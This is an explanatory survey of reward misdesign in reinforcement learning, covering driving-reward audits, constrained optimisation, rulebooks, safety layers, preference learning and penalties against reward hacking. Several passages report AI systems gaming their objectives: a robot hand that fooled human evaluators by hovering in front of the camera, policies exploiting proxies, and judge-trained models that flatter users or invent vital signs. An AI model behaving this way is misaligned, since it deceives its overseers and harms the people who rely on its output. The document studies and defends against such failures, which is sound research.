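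Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They devised eight checks that a designer can make without training anything new. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of results? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 papers |
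| Does it rank journeys as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | One car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count something twice? | No count; collisions and repair costs can overlap |
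| Did the designers tune it by watching the agent train? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper specify the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

The first check is for shaping rewards. In one paper, the reward function penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a safe method, such as potential-based shaping.

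The second check compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that never leaves its parking space. The paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, uses a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 501 points, and staying parked earns none.

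#### How far a car may drive per crash

The third check finds the crash rate at which a reward values driving and staying put equally, called the *indifference point*. One reward in the audit, for crossing road junctions, gives 1 point for getting across, deducts 10 for a collision, and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20. The three possible outcomes then score as follows:

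- crossing safely: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- staying put: −1
- crashing halfway: −0.1 − 10 = −10.1

If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and staying put are worth the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is about 5.06 safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway, so the car covers (5.06 + 0.5) × 20, or about 110 metres per crash. The reward therefore favours driving over staying put for any car that can go further than 110 metres between crashes.

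The strictest of the nine rewards required about one kilometre per crash. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far. To demand that much of the junction reward, a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000, since a safe crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying put and there would have to be about 100,000 of them per crash. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

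The true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how well the car currently drives. A designer might still choose a small penalty, worried that a large one would teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues write that the designer can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

#### The fallen rider as a weighted sum

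Another reward in the audit, for a system called CIRL, deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues calculate that it also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second the car spends in the oncoming lane. The car gains points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour at each of these tenth-of-a-second steps.

Suppose a CIRL car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can avoid a fallen rider only by spending two seconds in the oncoming lane. The car loses a net 40 points at each of 20 steps, then gains 60 per step for the rest of a long journey. With the system's discount factor of 0.9, the swerve is worth about −278. Hitting the rider ends the episode and is worth −100, so it scores higher than swerving. A one-second swerve is worth about −51, so a designer who tested only short swerves would see the car avoid the rider every time. These values are calculated from the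 published formula, and nobody has reported a car behaving this way.

### Limits instead of weights

A larger penalty would fix the two-second swerve, but a longer swerve or a different speed could again make hitting the rider the better choice. The penalty for killing the drone operator in Colonel Hamilton's story had the same weakness, because a larger mission could outweigh it. A constraint instead states the result that the designer requires. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of a *constrained decision problem*:

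maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, as before. J_C(π) is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way, and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, d limits the expected number of collisions per journey. The designer of the junction reward could limit crashes to one per 100,000 crossings without working out the corresponding penalty of 180,000.

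Most learning algorithms need a single number to maximise, so researchers usually convert the problem into its *Lagrangian* form:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ acts as the price of a unit of cost. With λ fixed, this is a weighted sum again. The difference is that training adjusts the price, by alternating between improving the policy and updating λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

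The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 journeys, η is 1,000, λ starts at 0, and collisions are not discounted over time. If the first policy crashes on 5 per cent of journeys, λ rises by 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.001) = 49. If the next crashes on 1 per cent, λ rises by another 9, to 58. It keeps rising until the car meets the limit, and falls if the car becomes safer than required.

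Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalties covering six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached it. The multiplier method achieved 84 per cent accuracy at the limit, against 74 per cent for the closest penalty. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also warns that good penalties can be hard to find.

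Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits make a team more accountable than penalties do. A team can describe lowering a penalty as routine tuning, even if the system becomes less safe, whereas raising the permitted number of collisions visibly changes the requirement. Anyone can also compare the result with the stated limit. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, such as a smooth ride.

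#### A patrol that no fixed weights produce

For some tasks, no fixed weights produce the required behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The agent can stay in either region but must leave the base after one step.

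Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step at the base and λ points per step in either region. If λ is below 1, its best policy is to return to the base every second step, so it spends only half its time in the regions instead of the required two-thirds. If λ is above 1, its best policy is to stay in one region forever. If λ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one. If the regions have different weights, the agent neglects the one with the lower weight.

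This result and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) are both correct, although they appear to conflict. The paper proves that constrained and weighted problems lead to the same set of best trade-offs. At λ = 1, the right patrol is one of the best policies under the weighted reward, but it ties with many wrong ones.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. The agent learns a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent meets every limit in the long run with probability one, provided some policy could meet all of them with some margin.

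#### What a limit on the average allows

That guarantee applies to averages over time, and the standard constraint limits an average over journeys, so a car that hits a rider on one journey in 1,000 meets a limit of 0.001 collisions per journey. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that such constraints can still permit rare catastrophes.

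Discounting the cost can weaken the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a collision after one minute counts as 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024 of a collision. A car that crashed after a minute on every journey would therefore meet a limit of 0.01.

Designers can require more than an acceptable average cost. In one method, the agent tracks how much of its cost budget remains. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that if some policy stays within the budget on every run, an infinite penalty for exceeding it ensures that the best policy does too. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to limit total violations during learning.

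Training may also fail to find the policy the theory describes. Multipliers can overshoot and oscillate, and *CSPO* (2026) reports that a common remedy, an extra penalty on the squared violation, can make the multipliers grow too quickly. Ramirez and colleagues warn that even a system that meets its limits in training may break them on new data.

### Ordered rules

In the scooter incident, the car could not have met limits of zero on both collisions and lane departures. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign of such a conflict. This helps a developer during training, but a car on the road must still choose an action when it cannot meet both limits.

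*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such cases, designed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function r that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). This means x can violate a rule more than y does only if x violates a more important rule less.

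If a rule against collisions ranks above a rule against leaving the lane, swerving around a rider is better than hitting the rider, however long the swerve lasts. No fixed weight on collisions can guarantee this if the lane penalty grows without limit. Weights can work if each rule is either kept or broken, with no degrees of violation. Chang and colleagues give each broken rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together.

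But a rule that can only be kept or broken gives no guidance once the car has to break it. Censi and colleagues therefore measure speeding by how long the car exceeds the limit, and a collision with a person by the energy transferred to the body. A car that cannot avoid the rider will still brake, because braking reduces that energy.

If a planner gave strict priority to minimising expected harm to people, even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh any amount of progress, and the best plan would usually be to stay parked. An order of priority therefore needs a tolerance, such as a risk level below which the safety rule counts as satisfied. Choosing that level raises the same question as choosing the indifference point.

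#### Who is at fault

The order of the rules can be wrong. Censi and colleagues tested their planner in left-hand traffic, with two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and, braking at its limit of 3.5 metres per second squared, needed about 12.9 metres to stop. Under rules that treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way.

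The second order reduces the company's liability. But suppose the car could avoid the fallen rider only by scraping an oncoming car. If the law blamed the rider for the fall and the company for the scrape, this order would favour hitting the rider. Placing a rule against harming people above both collision rules would prevent this. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example hierarchy and argue that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

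### Rules about time

Many traffic rules concern when things happen. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, and Chang and colleagues use a version called signal temporal logic for most of their 19 driving rules. It has two main operators:

- G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment from a to b seconds from now.

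Two rules for the scooter incident might be

G[0,10] (distance to rider ≥ 1 metre)

G[0,10] (over the centre line ⇒ F[0,3] back in lane)

The second rule means that whenever the car crosses the line in the next ten seconds, it must be back in its lane within three seconds. A program can check both rules against a recorded or simulated journey and compute a *robustness* score, which measures the margin by which the car kept or broke a rule. For the first rule, the score is the car's smallest distance from the rider minus 1 metre, so a car that passes 0.6 metres away scores −0.4.

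A formal rule can still misstate what people want. The usual score for staying in the drivable area measures how much of the car is outside it. Chang and colleagues found that once the whole car is outside, driving further away does not make the score worse, so they added a term for the car's distance from the drivable area.

They also give two versions of the rule for keeping clear of other vehicles. One scores a path by its worst violation, and the other by the sum of its violations. Suppose one path comes 0.5 metres too close at a single time step, and another comes 0.2 metres too close at each of ten steps. Scoring by the worst violation gives 0.5 and 0.2, so the second path is better. Scoring by the sum gives 0.5 and 2, so the first path is better.

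Precise rules make such choices easy to find and debate, and Knox and colleagues' checks also apply to these rules. Chang and colleagues compared their rulebooks with people's preferences between driving paths in a public dataset and found that the two agreed well.

There is less evidence from the road. Censi and colleagues reported in 2019 that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Their paper shows planned paths but gives no accident rates, and Chang and colleagues' 2026 tests of driving software were in simulation, so neither study can show whether cars that use ordered rules crash less often in service than cars that use weighted sums.

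### Overriding unsafe actions

Designers can add a *run-time safety layer*, which checks each action the policy chooses before the system carries it out and replaces any that would lead to danger. They then don't have to rely on the policy having learned the rules.

The layer must act before the car breaks a rule. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / 12, or about 19 metres, to stop. If a stationary obstacle fills the road 15 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The layer therefore has to keep the car in states that always leave it a safe course of action. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a car overtaking a long truck complies with every rule until it nears a no-overtaking sign, when it may no longer have room to return to its lane.

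*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two common designs for run time assurance. One hands control to a simple backup controller when the policy's action would take the system out of the safe set. The other changes the action only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect safety layer in place, an optimal policy performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy, as long as the layer stays on. A perfect layer blocks every action that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set and changes no other actions. If training starts inside that set, the system never fails, even while it is learning. In simulated tests, they recorded no safety violations during training.

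The safe set is hard to know. If the layer for the Waymo car is designed to allow for a fall whenever the car passes a rider, it must keep the car slow enough to stop in time. To stop within 5 metres at the braking rate above, the car could go no faster than √(2 × 6 × 5), or about 7.7 metres per second (28 kilometres per hour), even if it braked without delay. If the layer is designed on the assumption that riders will not fall, the car can go faster, but the guarantee no longer covers the scooter incident.

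Designers can train a neural network to estimate the safe set, but they then lose the guarantee of perfect safety. In the two environments in *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained with a fixed learned layer had safety rates of 99.98 per cent and 100 per cent.

#### Learning to lean on the override

A policy trained with a safety layer may never learn to be safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, some with one of several kinds of safety layer and others with none. The table shows the success rates for one learning algorithm and one kind of layer.

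| Task | Penalty when the layer intervened | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents came to depend on the layer and others did not, partly by chance. A penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely. Across the experiments, the agents that performed best without a layer were generally those that had trained without one and lost points for breaking safety limits. Agents can be trained this way only where failures during training do no harm.

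Oh and colleagues' theorem suggests leaving the layer on instead. Removing it from training also has a drawback, because the policy may keep attempting actions that the layer blocks. In *FAITH*, performance fell when the policy did not train through the layer. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing an override and its penalty tripled a measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target.

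Whether an agent's dependence on the layer matters is therefore a question of how likely the layer is to fail. If a docking layer were unavailable on one attempt in 100, the first two-dimensional agent would still succeed about 91 per cent of the time, but it would be more likely to fail than to dock on the attempt without the layer. A layer that relies on the same sensors as the policy could also fail just when the policy makes a mistake.

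### Terms that resist a formula

Constraints, ordered rules and safety layers all need someone to state what is forbidden. Knox and colleagues tried to write "obeying the law" as one term in a driving reward and found it hard even for ordinary traffic. Legal penalties include fines, time in court and prison, which have no common unit, and they leave out harm to other people. One solution is to convert everything into money. The US Department of Transportation already values the prevention of a death at $11.6 million in 2020 dollars when it assesses policies.

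Proportionality in the law of armed conflict is harder to convert into an objective. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A weighted sum would need an exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage, which the law does not supply. A fixed limit on civilian harm would stay the same however much the attack could achieve. Under strict priority, ranking civilian harm first would forbid every attack with any expected civilian harm, and ranking military advantage first would permit any amount of harm for a slightly greater advantage.

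Designers can still formalise narrower rules, such as a ban on striking listed hospitals or on firing without approval, and leave a commander to judge proportionality. A safety layer can enforce such a ban only if its data are up to date. In the Minab strike, the data were reportedly out of date.

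## Correcting the objective and limiting departures from known behaviour

Constraints, ordered rules and safety layers protect only against dangers that somebody thought to write down. Other methods start from the assumption that the written reward is incomplete. One approach is to treat the reward as evidence of what the designers want and to add other evidence, such as people's judgements of the system's behaviour. Another is to trust the reward least in unfamiliar situations, which its designers probably never considered, and so to keep the system close to known behaviour.

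### Reading a reward in its context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. Alice expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, and gives dirt the higher reward. Once deployed, the robot meets lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

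A reward with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's test maps, which had no lava. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence about lava either way. Inverse reward design makes this exact by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true return of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the designer's proxy.

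Suppose that β is 1 and Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 5 to her and the grass route 3. If she likes grass, these values are swapped. She writes the dirt proxy with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.88, if she dislikes grass, and 0.12 if she likes it. If both tastes were equally likely beforehand, choosing the dirt proxy makes it 88 per cent likely that she dislikes grass. Neither route crosses lava, so the probability that she minds lava does not change.

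The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose that lava is equally likely to carry a penalty of 10 points or none, and that a shortcut through it saves 6 points. The shortcut gains 1 point on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route whose worst case across the sample is best. The shortcut's worst case is a loss of 4 points, so the robot goes round.

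They tested this on small simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. The robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that followed the proxy literally. In another test, two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot that followed the proxy literally did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the possible true rewards from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

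A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only candidates that were weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any candidates for which the Bayesian calculation is feasible.

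More evidence can reduce the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats these rewards as observations of one true reward. This made the designers' work easier and led to better behaviour. If one of Alice's environments had contained lava, the reward she wrote for it would probably have shown whether lava should be avoided.

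### Learning from comparisons

For some tasks, people cannot write even a rough reward, but they know good behaviour when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. In their method, people watch two short clips of the agent and say which they prefer. A neural network learns a reward that predicts these choices, and the agent trains on that reward while people continue to compare new clips. The predicted probability that someone prefers clip 1 is

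P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. A clip that scores 1 point more than the other should win 73 per cent of the time.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare them, so 700 comparisons for simulated robots took less than an hour. The agents learned most of the tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback, and people judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience. Christiano and colleagues also used about an hour of feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

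The method cannot correct errors in the comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

More feedback of the same kind would not have helped. If evaluators cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one, they prefer each about half the time, and under the preference formula the learned reward then gives both the same score. Training favours whichever is easier, which is probably hovering. A second camera could have let evaluators tell the two apart.

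### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons discards what the designer already knows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written proxy and uses comparisons to correct it, in a repeated cycle:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and ask people to compare complete runs, one from each.
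3. Fit a correction g, a neural network that gives a number for each state, action and next state, and make the new reward the proxy plus g.
4. Return to the first step with the new reward.

In the invented merging example, stranding a car scores 28.5 and merging scores 25, but people prefer the run in which the car merges. The correction has to close this 3.5-point gap, which it could do by raising the score for merging or lowering the score for stranding.

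The method fits a correction to the proxy so that it predicts people's choices, with two penalties on changing the proxy's scores. If the proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the method penalises changes to either score. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the method penalises changes to the score of the run people preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the other run. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which is the usual problem in reward hacking. Both penalties fade over time so that the method can also repair proxies with other faults.

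The reference policy's runs are often better than the hacked ones but still not good. For example, the reference driver may merge but brake more than necessary, so raising the score of the whole run would also reward the unnecessary braking. When the researchers removed the two penalties, the corrected reward overrated the reference policy's mistakes, and performance became less stable.

#### The guarantee and the results

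Once another round of training no longer changes the optimised policy, the theorem guarantees that this policy does at least as well as the reference. By then, people have compared the two policies' runs. If the reference's runs were better, a reward that agreed with those comparisons would not favour the optimised policy over the reference.

The first theorem requires people to compare every pair of runs that the two policies can produce, make no errors, and judge each run by how far its actions fell short of the best ones. The corrected reward must also agree with every comparison. A second theorem shows that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, so the limit on the average shortfall becomes ten times smaller after a hundred times as many rounds. But this theorem covers a version of the method that also searches for informative comparisons,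 and the researchers did not use that version in their experiments.

The tests covered the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and a small grid world. After two corrections, the method did much better than the alternatives on every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on every task. Methods that learned from scratch sometimes caught up, but their performance often rose and fell as they received more comparisons, so a developer without access to the true reward would not know when to stop.

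The results come from three training runs per method, and a program made the comparisons using the true reward with some random error. Because the program had access to everything that matters, these tests could not reproduce the grasping robot's failure. The repaired reward also still had flaws in the insulin task, where longer training on it eventually made the policy worse.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

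The second idea needs no new feedback. From their definition of reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower limit on how well a new policy must do compared with the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where P is the new policy's gain over the reference in the proxy reward and G its gain in the true reward. Both are discounted averages per step, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. The term χ², or chi-squared, measures the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures:

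χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the reference policy's share. If the two policies behave identically, χ² is zero. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time on state-action pairs that the reference policy rarely visits, and it is infinite if the new policy visits a pair that the reference policy never does.

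The table applies the formula to three new policies in the earlier example, where the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.995. In ordinary situations the two rewards are equal, either +1 or −1, but in one situation in a million the proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is −100.

| New policy | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in good ordinary situations | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
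| The same, but in the rare situation 1% of the time | 1.01 | 10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Always in the rare situation | 2 | 1,000 | −100 | −99.5 |

Training on the proxy alone produces the policy in the last row. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to √χ² times a constant that depends on the correlation and is about 0.1 in this example. The first policy then scores 0.9, the second about −0.01 and the third about −99.5, so training on the penalised reward produces the first.

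The KL divergence, the usual penalty for language models, would be much less effective here because it rises only from 0.69 in the first row to 0.77 in the second, while √χ² rises tenfold.

#### Why action probabilities are not enough

Developers usually penalise changes in the probability of each action, which are easy to calculate. But small changes in many decisions can lead to very different states. Suppose, ignoring the body's own regulation, that a low dose of insulin raises a patient's glucose by one unit and a high dose lowers it by one. The reference policy chooses each dose half the time, and a new policy chooses the low dose 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.005 at each decision.

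The insulin simulation lasts 5,760 decisions, or 20 days. In that time the new policy raises glucose by 576 units on average, whereas chance variation under the reference policy typically moves it by about 76 units. A penalty on occupancy measures detects this, because the patient spends most of the time at glucose levels that the reference policy almost never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum gain.

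For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly in a large state space, so the researchers train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the penalty.

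#### Results in traffic, epidemic and insulin control

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with values closer to zero being better. Both penalties use χ².

| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
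| Insulin | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all three tasks. If the improvement from training on the true reward counts as 100 per cent, the penalty achieved 84 per cent in traffic and 86 per cent in insulin control, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task, where the best of the other occupancy penalties reached 21 per cent. The penalty on action probabilities helped only in traffic.

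These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy.

### Preparing for the worst possible true reward

Liu and colleagues ask how badly a policy could do if the true reward were any function with the assumed correlation. Their training resembles a game in which an opponent chooses the worst such reward for the current policy, and the policy then adapts. The opponent's best choice has an exact formula, so training reduces to

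maximise r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

with the same symbols as before. This is the lowest true gain consistent with the correlation. It is a sharper limit than the previous one because it allows for departures from the reference that were necessary to earn the proxy reward. In the first row of the invented example, it guarantees a gain of 1.00 instead of 0.90.

The table compares the two methods in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their reference policies score differently from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the figures in the table are comparable only with each other. The last two columns use the formula's standardised units.

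| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |

The worst-case method did better on its own measure in every task, but the occupancy penalty achieved a higher true reward in the traffic task. In the epidemic task, the policy trained with the occupancy penalty did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Liu and colleagues found that the network for estimating occupancy had been trained too little. With more training, the occupancy penalty scored −11.06 in the epidemic task, almost as good as the worst-case method.

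The worst-case figures also show that the theory guaranteed little in practice. Gains are measured relative to the reference policy, so its worst case is zero. A worst case of −268 therefore means that the trained policy would do far worse than the reference under some reward with the assumed correlation. An ideal solution to the training problem would score at least zero, because copying the reference would score zero. Either the training or the occupancy estimates therefore fell well short of the ideal.

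Narrowing the set of possible rewards gives stronger guarantees. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst case was then positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task, as long as the true reward used only features already in the proxy. When it could include features missing from the proxy, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee no longer held if the designers had left something out, as they had with political cost in the epidemic task.

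#### Choosing the correlation

Both methods depend on r, which designers usually don't know. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of states and actions for which people can supply the true reward. If 100 independent examples show a correlation of 0.6, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.71.

Setting r low means placing less trust in the proxy, but it is not a safe default. In traffic, the worst-case method achieved a true reward of −750 with r set to 0.3, but −1,428 with r set to 0.1, which was worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value when there is no better basis for choosing r.

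### Quantilisers and envelope sampling

A *quantiliser* limits departures from the reference policy without estimating a correlation. Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention it as an alternative to their own approach. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top share q, in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to take them. With q at 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000. This guarantee holds however wrong the proxy is, but it weakens as q gets smaller.

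Envelope sampling is a way to choose which outputs experts should check before a language model is trained on scores from a cheap automated judge. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out that the judge may overrate a few kinds of output that the original model rarely produces. Experts who check typical outputs will seldom see these outputs, but training on the judge's scores will make them common.

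The method therefore selects outputs that would become likely under some plausible version of the true reward. It samples from a model optimised for the current judge and gives extra weight to that model's less probable outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this choice minimises an upper limit on the final model's shortfall. The proof assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both stay within a known distance of the original judge. Developers usually cannot verify this assumption.

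In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to correct the judge's instructions, then trained the model. Before training, 1.6 per cent of the model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. After training, the share was 19.8 per cent when the eight notes were typical ones and 1.0 per cent when the researchers chose them by envelope sampling. Another language model, rather than physicians, supplied the labels and ratings.

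A second experiment used a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answers. The original model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, and optimising for the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7 per cent. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33 per cent. With envelope sampling, the same number of labels reduced it to 2.1 per cent.

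### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The proxy, the environment it was written for and a set of candidate rewards | No general minimum performance | Avoided unforeseen lava in small simulated maps |
| Learning from comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of human judgements | Nothing if appearances mislead people | Learned most test tasks from 15 minutes to 5 hours of feedback |
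| Reward repair | A proxy, a reference policy and comparisons of complete runs | At least as good as the reference, if the comparisons are complete and free of errors | Matched or beat learning from nothing in four tasks |
| Occupancy penalty | A proxy, a reference policy and the correlation | A lower limit on the true gain | 84%, 11% and 86% of the possible gain in traffic, epidemic and insulin control |
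| Worst-case method | The same | The exact worst case for that correlation | Beat the reference in all three tasks, with a well-chosen correlation |
| Quantiliser | A proxy, a reference policy and a share q | Expected harm at most 1/q times the reference's | Not included in these experiments |
| Envelope sampling | An automated judge and a few expert labels | An upper limit on the shortfall, if the judge is nearly right | Notes with three or more invented vital signs: 1.0% instead of 19.8% |

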